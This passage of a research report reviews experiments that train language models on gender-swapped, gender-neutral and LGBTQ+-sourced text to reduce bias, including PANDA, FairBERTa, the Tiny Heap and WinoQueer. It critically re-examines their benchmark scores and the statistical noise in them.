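Grammar also causes problems, because "her" can correspond to "his" or "him" and a word list doesn't specify which is correct. In *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022) ran two existing rule-based programs on a sentence about a girl kissing her friend's cheek. One produced "kiss him friends cheek" and also changed the friend's sex, while the other left the sentence unchanged. Terms for race are even harder to swap because "black" and "white" usually refer to colours,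 so some earlier systems left them out.

Names indicate sex and race only loosely. When Qian and colleagues asked people to change a character named Malcolm to be African American, some changed the name and others kept it, since a character with that name might already be Black.

### PANDA, a dataset of human rewrites

Qian and colleagues, most of them at Facebook AI Research, tried to solve the grammar problem by having people swap the terms and then training a model to imitate them. Their dataset, PANDA, has 98,583 pairs of original and rewritten passages. Over five months, 524 crowdworkers produced it, averaging about 190 passages each.

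The passages came from books, Wikipedia, film reviews and sets of test questions. A program ranked them by how many names and demographic terms they contained, using a list of 785 terms and a tool that recognizes names. The crowdworkers then worked in three stages, beginning with marking the words that refer to a group and ending with rewriting the passage for a different group. Qian and colleagues reserved the harder material, such as long Wikipedia extracts, for 163 workers who had done well. About 70 per cent of the rewrites change gender, 15 per cent race or ethnicity and 15 per cent age. The racial categories come from the US census. Four experts checked a sample of 300 passages and judged the quality fairly high.

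Qian and colleagues then fine-tuned BART, a model with 406 million parameters, on these pairs. The resulting model, which they call the perturber, takes a passage, a word in it that refers to a person, and a target group, and rewrites every reference to that person to match the group. It scored 86.7 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human-written version, while the two rule-based programs scored 80.6 and 72.3. All three scores are high partly because most words in a passage stay the same. The perturber also made small mistakes, such as writing "A" before "Asian".

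The perturber's rewrite of one long passage is impressively fluent but historically nonsensical. The original describes how the young Queen Victoria, at odds with her mother, resisted pressure to marry Albert. The perturber changed her to King Victor and corrected every pronoun, so the passage is now about an unmarried nineteenth-century king who takes an interest in his future husband's education.

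Qian and colleagues accept this, arguing that research data need not copy the world as it is. However, they advise against using the method where facts matter, such as when training a misinformation detector. They also kept sentences in which a person's gender changes but the body parts mentioned do not, to include transgender people. The method weakens every association with a group, harmful or not, because it does not distinguish stereotypes from facts.

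### FairBERTa and the fairscore

Qian and colleagues tested the rewritten text by training a model, FairBERTa, on it from scratch. FairBERTa has the same design as RoBERTa, a masked language model from 2019, but was trained on text that the perturber had edited. The rewritten passages replaced the originals, so the amount of text stayed the same. This was pretraining rather than fine-tuning, and it used 256 graphics processors.

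The table gives percentages for two amounts of text. HolisticBias and the association tests count statistically significant differences between groups, so lower is better. The ideal CrowS-Pairs score is 50.

| Test | RoBERTa, 160 GB | FairBERTa, 160 GB | RoBERTa, 16 GB | FairBERTa, 16 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HolisticBias, gender | 40.6 | 35.7 | 36.1 | 19.9 |
| HolisticBias, race | 28.4 | 27.6 | 27.3 | 23.8 |
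| HolisticBias, age | 36.4 | 41.7 | 42.9 | 38.9 |
| Word and sentence associations | 60.0 | 36.7 | 53.5 | 40.0 |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 55.0 | 51.5 | 52.3 | 51.9 |
| CrowS-Pairs, race | 53.9 | 57.6 | 55.0 | 55.0 |
| CrowS-Pairs, age | 66.7 | 63.2 | 50.6 | 63.2 |

FairBERTa did better than RoBERTa in ten of the 14 comparisons, worse in three and the same in one. Results for gender improved every time, as might be expected, since gender accounts for most of PANDA. Results for race improved slightly on HolisticBias, but on CrowS-Pairs they stayed the same at 16 GB and got worse at 160 GB. Results for age improved in some comparisons and worsened in others. The 160 GB comparison is slightly less controlled, because it uses the published RoBERTa, not one that Qian and colleagues trained themselves. Accuracy on six ordinary language tasks hardly differed, averaging 84.3 per cent for RoBERTa and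 84.7 for FairBERTa at the larger size.

The part of the study closest to this report's subject is what Qian and colleagues call fairtuning, which means fine-tuning a model for a task, such as judging whether a review is positive, on examples that the perturber has rewritten. They measured the result with a new test, the fairscore:

fairscore = examples whose predicted label changes after rewriting / all examples

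The fairscore is the fraction of a model's labels that change when the perturber alters the demographics of the people in the text, so a lower score is better. If a model labels 500 reviews and 20 labels change, the fairscore is 0.04.

Fairtuning cut the larger RoBERTa's average score over five tasks from 4.66 to 3.23 per cent. FairBERTa averaged 3.57 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning and 3.19 per cent with fairtuning. So fairtuning an ordinary model gave nearly all the benefit of fairtuning FairBERTa, without rewriting 160 GB of text and pretraining again. But on one small task, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, fairtuning raised the larger RoBERTa's score from 4.03 to 6.45 per cent.

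These differences are small, and the test favours the method because the same perturber edits both the training and test examples. A fairscore also has no baseline for ordinary rewording, so some of the labels that changed might also have changed if the edit had replaced "restaurant" with "café". Sometimes the label should change. Under some definitions, an insult counts as hate speech when aimed at women but not at men, and Qian and colleagues warn against using the fairscore in such cases.

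### Adding context to the swapped sentences

Training on swapped text can make a model less fluent, because much of that text is stilted. In 2026, Parihar and colleagues tried to fix this with a larger model. Their program swaps the gender words in a collection of news commentary. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, then rephrases each swapped sentence with more context so that it reads more like normal prose.

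A filter removes the 30 per cent of sentences that the smaller model is least certain about. The program samples several rephrasings of a sentence and groups those that mean the same thing, which it checks by testing whether each implies the other. It adds up the probability p(Cⱼ) of each group of meanings and computes the semantic entropy:

SE ≈ −(1/|C|) Σⱼ log p(Cⱼ)

If one group has a probability of 0.9, the entropy is 0.11. If four groups each have a probability of 0.25, the entropy is 1.39, and the sentence is more likely to be removed. The smaller model then trains on the remaining sentences.

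The table compares the untouched models with plain swapping and with the new method on the gender items of the two benchmarks.

| Model and training | StereoSet stereotype score | StereoSet language score | Combined score (icat) | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, untouched | 59.95 | 79.87 | 63.96 | 58.01 |
| BERT, plain swapping | 58.55 | 68.41 | 56.71 | 54.96 |
| BERT, with context | 57.75 | 78.67 | 66.48 | 53.43 |
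| GPT-2, untouched | 63.17 | 77.46 | 57.04 | 51.52 |
| GPT-2, plain swapping | 57.34 | 69.61 | 59.39 | 50.01 |
| GPT-2, with context | 56.13 | 75.25 | 66.01 | 50.76 |

The new method improves on plain swapping mainly in fluency. Plain swapping lowered BERT's language score by 11 points, while the new method lowered it by only one. The stereotype score improved by about a point in each model, which is too little to mean much. On CrowS-Pairs, GPT-2 trained with plain swapping scored marginally closer to 50, although Parihar and colleagues say that the new method beat plain swapping on all these measures.

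The researchers also fine-tuned the models for practical tasks, including guessing people's occupations from short biographies, and measured the gap between men and women. On most of these tasks, the new method did about as well as plain swapping. Its better-written training text kept the model fluent but did little more than plain swapping to make treatment equal.

*LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (2025) tested the same idea earlier, comparing plain swaps with a model's rewrites on a classification task, and had a similar result. Plain swaps cut the accuracy gap between male and female examples from 7.2 to 0.7 percentage points. The rewrites cut it to 1.9 points but gave higher overall accuracy.

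### Ten edited examples

Gender-neutral rewriting is easier to automate than gender swapping because the program doesn't need to invent a plausible person of the other sex. It also seemed to need very little data. In *Language Models Get a Gender Makeover*, Thakur, Jain and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned BERT on just ten edited examples, fewer than the 80 answers in OpenAI's dataset, and reported a clear reduction in gender bias.

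They let BERT choose the examples. For each passage in a dataset, a program blanked out the gendered words and compared the confidence with which BERT predicted the female and male versions of each:

total confidence difference = | Σᵢ ( f(female wordᵢ) − f(male wordᵢ) ) |

Thakur and colleagues took the passages with the strongest bias, in sets of 10, 50 or 100. This is sensible, because the model can learn little from a passage on which it is already neutral. But their measure of bias is crude. It adds up the differences before taking the absolute value, so a passage with one strongly female blank and one strongly male blank can score zero. The choice of words also matters. In one dataset, the pair with the second-largest difference was "Will" and "May", which were meant as names, but this version of BERT ignores capital letters, so they are indistinguishable from the verbs.

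Thakur and colleagues tried three kinds of edit. The first replaced every gendered word with "person". The second used neutral equivalents, such as "they" for "he" and "schoolkid" for "schoolgirl". The third used phrases that mention both sexes in random order, such as "she and he" or "either girl or boy". They then trained BERT for 30 passes over the ten examples, counting the loss only on the gendered words. The examples were fairly long. Sets of ten from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, had 191 gendered words on average.

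For comparison, Thakur and colleagues ran four existing methods with 100 examples each: counterfactual swapping, extra dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), SentenceDebias, and INLP. The last two remove a gender direction from the model's internal vectors.

| Method | Stereotype score | Language score | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched BERT | 60.3 | 84.2 | 57.3 |
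| Counterfactual swapping | 60.0 | 83.5 | 56.1 |
| Dropout | 60.5 | 83.8 | 56.0 |
| SentenceDebias | 59.2 | 84.2 | 53.8 |
| INLP | 58.2 | 83.4 | 55.7 |
| Both-sexes phrases, 10 examples | 59.4 | 80.3 | 54.6 |
| Both-sexes phrases, 100 examples | 58.0 | 78.7 | 54.5 |
| Neutral words, 10 examples | 60.3 | 84.0 | 55.5 |
| Neutral words, 100 examples | 60.8 | 83.6 | 56.5 |

Neutral words did not improve the StereoSet stereotype score. Phrases like "she and he" lowered it by one or two points but also lowered the language score by four to six, probably because text full of them is odd. SentenceDebias did better on CrowS-Pairs than any of the edited datasets, without reducing fluency.

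Thakur and colleagues also report combined scores. The highest is 72.5, for BERT trained on ten examples with neutral words, compared with 70.3 for untouched BERT. These scores don't follow from the other columns in their results. Applied to those columns, the standard icat formula gives 66.9 for untouched BERT and between 65.1 and 66.6 for the four edited versions, so by that formula none of them improved overall.

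Their few chosen sample outputs also can't show whether the training reduced bias. Before fine-tuning on the both-sexes phrases, BERT completed one sentence as "She is very caring and kind but not good at what she does." Afterward, it used "he" in both places. Neither version is more biased than the other, because the bias lies in how often each pronoun appears across many sentences.

Thakur and colleagues show that ten examples can change a small model's scores, but their study doesn't show that the model became fairer in use, and they explicitly don't claim that it did.

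### The catalogue of 692 terms and the Tiny Heap

Most neutral rewriting had used short lists of words, mainly occupations. Bartl and Leavy looked for many more by searching for nouns that begin or end with a gender marker, such as "-man", "-woman", "-boy", "-girl" or "man-". They searched the same 200 million tokens of web text in which they had counted "spokesman" and "spokeswoman".

The search took three rounds. First, a program extracted candidate words and the researchers removed false ones by hand, such as "ramen", "german", surnames and misspellings, which left 663 words. They then dropped words missing from BabelNet, an online dictionary that combines several others. This removed slang and one-off coinages and left 417. Finally, they checked the list by hand again, removing words unrelated to gender, such as "boycott", and characters such as Batgirl, and adding any missing masculine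 partner of a feminine word. About 350 nouns remained, of which only about a fifth were feminine.

Bartl and Leavy then agreed on one neutral equivalent for each noun. Sometimes they only changed the ending, as in "chairperson". In other cases they chose a synonym ("assassin" for "hitman"), a noun made from the verb ("hunter" for "huntsman") or the word without its prefix ("crush" for "man-crush"). The catalogue had 692 pairs, including plurals, while an earlier list they compared it with had 91.

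For training text, Bartl and Leavy collected the Heap, 250 million tokens from web pages, news and Wikipedia. They cut this to 50 million tokens, then kept only the lines in which a program had replaced a gendered noun with a neutral one. The result, the Tiny Heap, has 514,000 tokens and exists in two versions. In one, only the nouns are changed. In the other, a second program also changed "he" and "she" to the singular "they", so "He told newsmen at the scene" becomes "They told reporters at the scene". Apart from leaving proper names alone, the programs replaced words without regard to context, and Bartl and Leavy admit that some sentences may be ungrammatical or make no sense.

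They fine-tuned GPT-2, RoBERTa-large and Microsoft's PHI-1.5 on each version, for one pass and for three. The twelve runs took a total of 30 hours on one graphics processor. The table compares the original models with those trained for three passes on the version with both nouns and pronouns changed. For RedditBias, a more negative value means a stronger stereotype. HONEST is the percentage of hurtful completions.

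| Model | CrowS-Pairs | RedditBias, gender | RedditBias, queerness | HONEST, men and women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 56.87 → 54.20 | −1.28 → −1.54 | −1.65 → −1.09 | 14.0 → 12.4 |
| PHI-1.5 | 55.73 → 51.91 | −1.83 → −2.71 | −0.34 → −2.16 | 7.9 → 9.3 |
| RoBERTa | 60.15 → 49.04 | −0.50 → 0.22 | 1.50 → 2.18 | 3.5 → 2.8 |

All twelve of Bartl and Leavy's runs scored closer to 50 on CrowS-Pairs than the original model did, which fits their description of an overall reduction in stereotyping. On RedditBias, however, the gender score moved toward the stereotype in ten runs. In every run, PHI-1.5, the newest of the three models, got worse on RedditBias for both gender and queerness and produced more hurtful completions about men and women.

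Bartl and Leavy did not test whether the training harmed the models' other abilities.

### How much of this is noise?

GPT-2's lower score on CrowS-Pairs may not be real progress, because the change amounts to only seven of the 262 pairs in the gender part of the test. The model went from making the stereotyped choice in 149 pairs (56.87 per cent) to making it in 142 (54.20 per cent).

Whether seven is a lot depends on how many pairs changed in total. If the training had no real effect on stereotyping but slightly disturbed the model's probabilities, each changed pair would be like a coin toss, equally likely to switch to the stereotyped choice or away from it. If n pairs changed, the numbers switching in each direction would typically differ by about √n.

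Bartl and Leavy don't report how many pairs changed, but their figures imply at least 17. GPT-2's stereotyped choices rose from 85 to 90 on the pairs that state a stereotype and fell from 64 to 52 on the pairs that contradict one, so at least five pairs changed for the worse and twelve for the better. If only those 17 changed, which is the strongest case for a real effect, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 14 per cent of the time. If 57 changed, 32 for the better and 25 for the worse, the figure would be more than 40 per cent. Both cases are compatible with no effect.

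Thakur and colleagues' best result with ten examples lowered the score on the same pairs from 57.3 to 54.6, which is also a difference of about seven pairs.

Chance probably doesn't explain RoBERTa's fall of 11 points. The fall is a net change of about 29 pairs, and chance would be a plausible explanation only if roughly 220 of the 262 pairs had changed. But the size of the fall depends heavily on the training settings. After one pass instead of three, the same data lowered RoBERTa's score only to 56.3, while the version without edited pronouns lowered it to 50.2. The final score of 49.0 is also an average of opposite leanings on two kinds of sentence.

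### The case for neutral wording, and against it

The case for neutral wording comes from research on people. When a text refers to "chairmen", readers tend to think of men, even if the writer means everybody. Neutral or inclusive forms make readers more likely to think of women and non-binary people. For job titles, where sex is almost always irrelevant, neutral words are also more accurate. But Bartl and Leavy (2024) point out in a separate workshop paper that most researchers who study models assume these benefits carry over from human readers to models.

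Bartl, Murphy and Leavy (2025) later tested the assumption in *Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs*. They gave models pairs of sentences such as "The athlete was waiting on the steps. It was obvious that…" and measured the probability of "he", "she" and "they" as the next word. Other pairs used plural nouns followed by "men", "women" or "people". One of the models was the GPT-2 trained on the Tiny Heap.

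That model learned to overuse "they", giving it the highest probability even after "sportswoman", which makes the person's sex clear. After neutral plural nouns such as "athletes", its most likely continuation was "men", while for the other English models, including the original GPT-2, it was generally "people". Bartl and colleagues call this result the opposite of what the training was meant to achieve, and suggest replacing fewer words.

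A model fine-tuned on neutral text can learn to write "they" but keep its old preference between "he" and "she" when it does use a gendered pronoun. The training loss helps explain why. When every sentence in the training text has a gender-swapped copy, "he" and "she" appear equally often after "nurse", so the model gets a lower loss by making them equally probable. Neutral text has only "they", so once the model makes "they" very probable, its loss is close to the minimum however it divides the small remaining probability between "he" and "she".

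In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) asked six recent commercial models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to continue a story about a talking animal of unstated sex. They collected 23,800 stories about bears, pigs, cats and other animals. The model avoided gender in 57 per cent of them, by writing "it" (or occasionally "they") or by repeating the animal's name. The animal was male in 40.6 per cent and female in 2.2 per cent.

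An earlier survey had given 1,327 people a nearly identical task. They made the animal male about as often as the models did, in 39.9 per cent of stories, but made it female more often, in 13.4 per cent. Among animals with a sex, a quarter were female in the human stories, compared with one in twenty in the models' stories. In the models' stories, neutral wording had mostly replaced female characters. GPT-5.1, the newer of the two OpenAI models, made 65.2 per cent of its animals male, the highest share of the six models.

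Finkley and colleagues conclude that aiming for neutrality in models may help erase the people the models should protect, and they would prefer models to distribute possibilities more evenly. Their evidence for the cause is indirect. Because the companies don't publish their training data, Finkley and colleagues infer from differences between models that post-training probably played a part. Still, the pattern matches what Bartl and colleagues found in GPT-2, where the training data are known.

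The objection is weaker for job titles. Changing "policeman" to "police officer" loses nothing, provided that the officers in the model's stories are not all men. The objection is strongest where sex is part of the information. A sentence about women's exclusion from universities loses its point if "women" becomes "people", and an answer about heart attacks may need to mention that women's symptoms can differ. Swapping the terms keeps a sentence specific but can make it false. A careful dataset would probably use neutral nouns for occupations, swap pronouns where either sex is plausible, and leave text unedited where it states a fact about a group. None of the experiments above trained a model on such a mixture. *Gender-Inclusive Language in Bias Measurement and Mitigation for Large Language Models*, Bartl's 2025 doctoral thesis, calls neutral training text "a promising approach", which is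 fair, although the approach is not yet proven.

### Results on newer and instruction-tuned models

Few experiments on edited text have used instruction-tuned models, which have already had SFT, and often preference training, to make them answer requests.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, included a form of counterfactual training among the methods they compared on the base versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They trained on the anti-stereotyped sentences from one part of StereoSet and tested on another. Such one-sided training can overshoot, as it did in one case, where Llama 3's score on the gender pairs of CrowS-Pairs fell from 60.3 to 40.1, about as far below 50 as it had been above. Mistral's fell only from 63.0 to 58.8, and its score on religion rose from 69.5 to 71.4. When Liu and colleagues instead fine-tuned Llama 3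 on equal numbers of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, its StereoSet score seldom fell below 50, as would be expected from balanced training.

Liu and colleagues' figures also show that ordinary instruction tuning barely reduces this kind of bias. Mistral's StereoSet stereotype score was 65.2 in both the base and instruction-tuned versions, and Llama 3's was 67.7 in the base version and 66.0 in the instruction-tuned one. Liu and colleagues did not try counterfactual training alone on the instruction-tuned versions. Their own method, which combines anti-stereotyped sentences with training to unlearn the stereotyped ones, lowered those versions' scores to 49.2 for Mistral and 48.4 for Llama 3, with only a slight loss of conversational quality.

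The most thorough work on instruction-tuned models concerns Polish. Polish nouns, adjectives and past-tense verbs carry gender, and writers use the masculine for mixed groups and often for individual women. Wróblewska and Żuk (2025), in *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning*, built a dataset of conventional passages with inclusive rewrites. Two annotators rewrote each text by hand and a third checked the results, which produced 23,532 training examples. Nearly 78 per cent of the edits name both sexes in paired forms, equivalent to "waiters and waitresses", and the rest use feminine or neutral expressions. The dataset has no non-binary forms because Polish has no settled ones yet.

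Wróblewska and Żuk used LoRA to fine-tune several instruction-tuned models and asked them to rewrite new passages inclusively. They scored the words each model added using F1, which combines precision (the share of its changes that were right) and recall (the share of the required changes that it made). Fine-tuning raised the score of the best model, the Polish Bielik-11B, from 0.5 to 68.7 out of 100. Without fine-tuning, detailed written guidelines in the prompt raised its score only to about 3. After fine-tuning, its accuracy on a general knowledge test in Polish fell slightly, from 56.6 to 55.7 per cent.

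Translation was less successful. On Wróblewska and Żuk's human-written English-to-Polish test, the fine-tuned Bielik scored 34.3 on BLEU, down from 41.5 before training, though they say that inclusive training need not reduce translation quality. BLEU may exaggerate the drop, since it penalizes correct translations that are worded differently from the reference.

The rewriting result is much larger than any in the English experiments, but it is different in kind because the model learned to edit text inclusively on request. Wróblewska and Żuk did not test whether the model also stopped making engineers men by default in the stories it writes.

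## Training on text by and about LGBTQ+ people

Exchanging "he" and "she" does little about stereotypes of gay, bisexual or transgender people, and one of the models that Bartl and Leavy trained on gender-neutral text scored worse on queerness afterward. Felkner, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards WinoQueer*, selected text by its source instead of changing its wording. They fine-tuned models on either news coverage of LGBTQ+ issues or posts from Twitter (now X), and predicted that the posts would reduce bias more because queer people had written them. *WinoQueer* (Felkner, Jang and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with more models and a much better test. The posts lowered the bias score more than the news coverage did in most models, but it is unclear whether their authorship contributed.

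### QueerNews and QueerTwitter

The researchers built QueerNews by searching US media for words such as "lesbian" and "trans" and for the official numbers of bills that would limit trans people's rights. For QueerTwitter, they searched for the same bill numbers and for hashtags such as #transrightsarehumanrights and #DontSayGay, then added other hashtags that often appeared alongside these. The 2023 versions cover January 2015 to September 2022. QueerNews has 118,894 articles and QueerTwitter has 4,339,205 tweets, and each has about 4.1 million sentences.

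Felkner and colleagues cleaned the tweets only lightly. In the pilot, they dropped hashtags that were unrelated to the community, such as #nails and #makeup, or that mainly advertised pornography. They kept other sexually explicit hashtags because filtering out explicit material can silence queer people. For the 2023 version, they also removed personally identifying information from the tweets. They expect that some spam and irrelevant tweets remain.

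None of these steps establishes who wrote a tweet. QueerTwitter could include tweets from a straight ally or a company marking the anniversary of the Stonewall riots, while a lesbian journalist's article would go into QueerNews. The experiments actually compare hashtagged posts, many of them activist, with news reports.

### The pilot on BERT

The 2022 test used pairs such as "James held hands with her" and "James held hands with him". The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the straight version.

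| Model | Original | After QueerNews | After QueerTwitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 73.77 | 57.32 | 55.33 |
| BERT-large | 76.33 | 70.30 | 71.76 |
| SpanBERT-base | 46.00 | 50.61 | 49.64 |
| SpanBERT-large | 48.37 | 56.28 | 44.04 |

The Cosmos article *Busting homophobic, anti-queer bias in AI language models* reports that measured bias fell from 74 to 55 per cent. That is correct for the smaller BERT model trained on tweets, but training it on news worked nearly as well. In the larger model, neither dataset had much effect, though news did slightly better.

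The pilot score also has little to do with stereotypes. Training on text that often mentions same-sex couples makes sentences about them less surprising to the model, which can lower the score even if the text is hostile to them. A score of 50 may not be the right target either, since most couples are opposite-sex. Felkner told Cosmos that models trained this way are less likely to write homophobic or transphobic text, but the pilot did not examine the models' writing.

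The researchers did check whether the training damaged other abilities. On a standard test of identifying which words refer to the same person or thing, the largest loss was 1.8 points, from 74.1 to 72.3. They had hoped the training would also narrow the accuracy gap between "she" and "he" on a similar test, but in most cases the gap grew slightly.

### A benchmark built from a survey

Felkner and colleagues built the 2023 benchmark WinoQueer by asking LGBTQ+ people which stereotypes had harmed them. They recruited 295 English-speaking adults through university mailing lists, online communities and social media. The researchers read every free-text answer and extracted short phrases such as "are sinful" and "are faking their identity".

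A program combined these phrases with 11 sentence templates, 60 names, three sets of pronouns and terms for nine identity groups. It paired each sentence with a copy about straight or cisgender (cis, meaning not transgender) people, for example "LGBTQ people are sinful" and "Heterosexual people are sinful". The benchmark has 45,540 pairs, and its result is the percentage in which the model gives the sentence about queer people the higher score. The ideal is again 50.

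For masked models, the score of a sentence is the one from CrowS-Pairs, which adds up the log-probabilities of the words that both versions share. For models that read from left to right, Felkner and colleagues replaced it with

score(S) = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | all words before uᵢ)

where the uᵢ are again the shared words. Suppose a model gives "sinful" a probability of 0.002 after "Queer people are" and 0.001 after "Straight people are", and treats the other shared words alike. The first sentence scores higher by ln 2, or 0.69, and the pair counts as stereotyped. It would count just the same if the probabilities were 0.00101 and 0.001.

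The left-to-right rule works badly when the identity term comes late. In the template "I don't like <name> because they are <identity>.", every shared word except the full stop comes before the identity term and so has the same probability in both versions. The result for such a pair depends only on whether the model gives the full stop a higher probability after "gay" or after "straight".

### Results on sixteen models

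The researchers tested 20 models, which had an average score of 66.5. The average was highest for stereotypes about asexual people (75.9) and lowest for those about "queer" people (60.0). They fine-tuned 16 of the models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, for one pass over each collection, which took about 2,000 GPU hours. The table gives the average and some of the more informative cases. The last row, calculated from the published scores, gives the models' average distance from 50 in either direction.

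| Model | Original | After QueerNews | After QueerTwitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 models | 66.49 | 57.22 | 49.52 |
| BERT-base (uncased) | 74.49 | 45.71 | 41.05 |
| RoBERTa-large | 71.09 | 57.19 | 58.45 |
| GPT-2 XL | 66.15 | 65.33 | 36.73 |
| BLOOM-560m | 65.08 | 73.89 | 42.45 |
| Average distance from 50 | 16.49 | 9.18 | 7.53 |

Training on news lowered the average score by 9.3 points, and training on tweets lowered it by 17.0. (The published figures, 10.28 and 17.98, are each about a point too high because of an error in the entry for one model, OPT-350m.) Tweets produced the lower score in 14 of the 16 models.

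A lower score isn't always better, however. After training on tweets, half the models scored below 50, meaning they applied the stereotypes more often to straight and cisgender people. Measured by distance from 50, the advantage of tweets over news shrinks from 7.7 points to 1.7, and six models did better with news. GPT-2 XL and BLOOM-560m account for about half of the 7.7 points.

The benefit also varied by identity. It was largest for stereotypes about LGBTQ people in general and much smaller for those about non-binary and asexual people. Training on tweets lowered the score more than training on news for most groups, but news lowered it more for "queer" and non-binary people. Felkner and colleagues suggest labelling the training text by identity and balancing it, neither of which they had done.

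### Why tweets might have worked better

Felkner and colleagues attribute the difference to queer people's own voices. There are at least three other candidates.

Tweets may simply be closer in style to the test. The benchmark consists of short, blunt opinions, some in the first person, which are common in tweets but rare in news. Similar style alone would make both sentences in a pair more probable, so it wouldn't necessarily change which one scores higher. But what a model learns about the word "queer" from short opinions is more likely to carry over to other short opinions. If style is the reason, tweets by straight allies would have worked as well.

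The stance of the texts is another possible explanation. Many of the hashtags belonged to campaigns against anti-trans bills, whereas a news report on such a bill would often quote its supporters too.

The most awkward explanation is that training made the model more negative about straight and cisgender people. In the example above, training could reverse the model's preference by lowering the probability of "sinful" after "Queer people are" from 0.002 to 0.0005, or by raising it after "Straight people are" from 0.001 to 0.003. The benchmark counts both as the same improvement. The second is quite plausible for tweets, because people seldom write "straight" or "cis" except when discussing queer issues, and some of those tweets are complaints. The many scores below 50 fit this explanation but don't prove it.

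Training also makes identity words more probable everywhere. Scoring only the words that both sentences in a pair share, as CrowS-Pairs does, partly guards against this problem. But Beuk and Spanakis (2026) point out in *WinoQueer-NL* that this cannot remove all effects of word frequency, because the probabilities of the shared words still depend on the identity word before them.

A score can also approach 50 because the model has become worse at language, so *AmchiBias* (2026), a test of stereotypes about groups in Goa, includes a separate check of language ability. The pilot's losses were small, which makes serious damage to BERT unlikely, but the 2023 study did not check language ability.

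A better experiment would compare posts by queer and straight authors, matched for topic, stance and length. Researchers would report the two probabilities in each pair separately and include harmless statements such as "Queer people are tall", whose probabilities should change little if the training affects only stereotypes.

### Later experiments

Menke and Hagendorff (2025), in *PRIDE*, tried to download both collections again. Twitter had closed its academic access in 2023, so they could not recover the tweets, and the original comparison can no longer be repeated. They retrieved 91,805 news pages, from 54 per cent of their links, and used LoRA to fine-tune three newer models on these pages. Each run took about 25 hours on four GPUs and trained 0.04 per cent of the weights. They tested the models on an enlarged WinoQueer that includes terms such as "enby" (non-binary) and "ace" (asexual).

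| Model | Gender identity | Sexual orientation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 74.83 → 58.83 | 70.45 → 43.74 |
| Mistral 7B | 86.78 → 44.11 | 79.39 → 44.43 |
| Gemma 7B | 74.86 → 21.07 | 65.20 → 33.83 |

News text therefore had a larger effect here than tweets did in the older models. Menke and Hagendorff present the drops as substantial gains in fairness, though they acknowledge that Gemma overcorrected. Gemma ended up further from 50 than it began on both halves of the test. Its score for "demisexual" fell from 99.6 to 1.9, which is still far from neutral. Menke and Hagendorff used no other bias test and did not measure general ability.

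In *Evaluating and Mitigating Anti-LGBTQ Biases in German and Multilingual Language Models*, Morch and Braun (2026) came closer to using community text. They collected 2,208 German posts from 11 servers of the social network Mastodon and added queer-themed articles from the left-wing newspaper *taz*, for a total of 4.9 million words. Even if the posts averaged 100 words, they would make up less than 5 per cent of the total, so the training text was mostly journalism. They trained eight small models on this text for three passes.

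They had two tests, a German translation of WinoQueer and 387 new pairs based on the experiences of 103 queer German speakers. These are the average scores before and after training:

| Group | Translated WinoQueer | German survey pairs |
|---|---|---|
| LGBTQ | 39.6 → 30.0 | 56.7 → 53.6 |
| Queer | 51.0 → 52.1 | 66.6 → 45.9 |
| Transgender | 64.6 → 62.3 | 63.5 → 49.2 |
| Non-binary | 68.7 → 56.9 | 35.7 → 31.8 |
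| Bisexual | 44.7 → 52.8 | 54.8 → 48.8 |
| Pansexual | 46.6 → 48.7 | 66.1 → 57.6 |
| Lesbian | 42.9 → 47.0 | 59.6 → 54.6 |
| Asexual | 47.6 → 57.7 | 63.5 → 47.3 |
| Gay | 56.4 → 50.9 | 58.2 → 40.5 |
| All pairs | 49.3 → 48.0 | 56.3 → 46.7 |

The training helped somewhat on the survey pairs, although some groups have few pairs and their scores are unstable. The average score on the translated pairs was already near 50 and barely changed, but individual models' scores changed a lot, with one going from 51.6 to 68.8 and another from 44.8 to 26.3. The models' average distance from 50 rose from 5.0 to 9.5 points, so the training made them worse on this test.

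Beuk and Spanakis have adapted the benchmark for Dutch but have not yet tried to reduce the bias it measures. In their survey, 43 queer Dutch speakers confirmed 145 of 171 translated stereotypes as relevant in the Netherlands and contributed to a list of 22 new ones, such as having blue hair. Across thirteen models, the average score was 79.0 for non-binary people and 37.0 for gay people, although the overall average of 50.5 looks ideal. Llama-3.2-1B scored 96.4 and 5.9 for the same two groups. Beuk and Spanakis refuse to call any score "fair" and warn that a very low score may only mean that the Dutch words for "straight" and "cis" are rare or unnatural in the sentence.

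### Consent, privacy and labour

The people who helped write the WinoQueer test had far more say in how their words were used than the people whose posts trained the models. Survey respondents read a warning and a consent form, could skip questions or stop, and knew that the researchers would publish short excerpts. Felkner and colleagues followed Twitter's terms of service and removed identifying details from the tweets, but they do not describe asking the users for permission. Morch and Braun also obtained consent for their survey but do not mention obtaining it for the Mastodon posts.

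Public posts are legal to read, and asking permission to use four million tweets is impractical. But someone who posts under #lesbianvisibilityday for friends and followers may not want the post used to train a company's model, and it may reveal their sexuality. Deleting the name gives limited protection if anyone can find the post by searching for its wording.

Stronger privacy makes it harder to tell whether a sample is representative. Beuk and Spanakis recorded their 43 respondents' identities but not their age, ethnicity or anything else, so they can't tell how representative the group is. Felkner and colleagues did ask for such details and found that their sample was skewed. Of those who answered, 79 per cent were under 30, 76 per cent lived in the United States and 2 per cent were Black. They collected no such information about the people who wrote the tweets.

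The work can also be distressing. Felkner, Thompson and May (2024), in *GPT is Not an Annotator*, describe spending hours reading accounts of violence against one's own community, and compare it to content moderation, which can cause post-traumatic stress. Unfunded projects must often ask people to do this without pay, as Morch and Braun did with their respondents.

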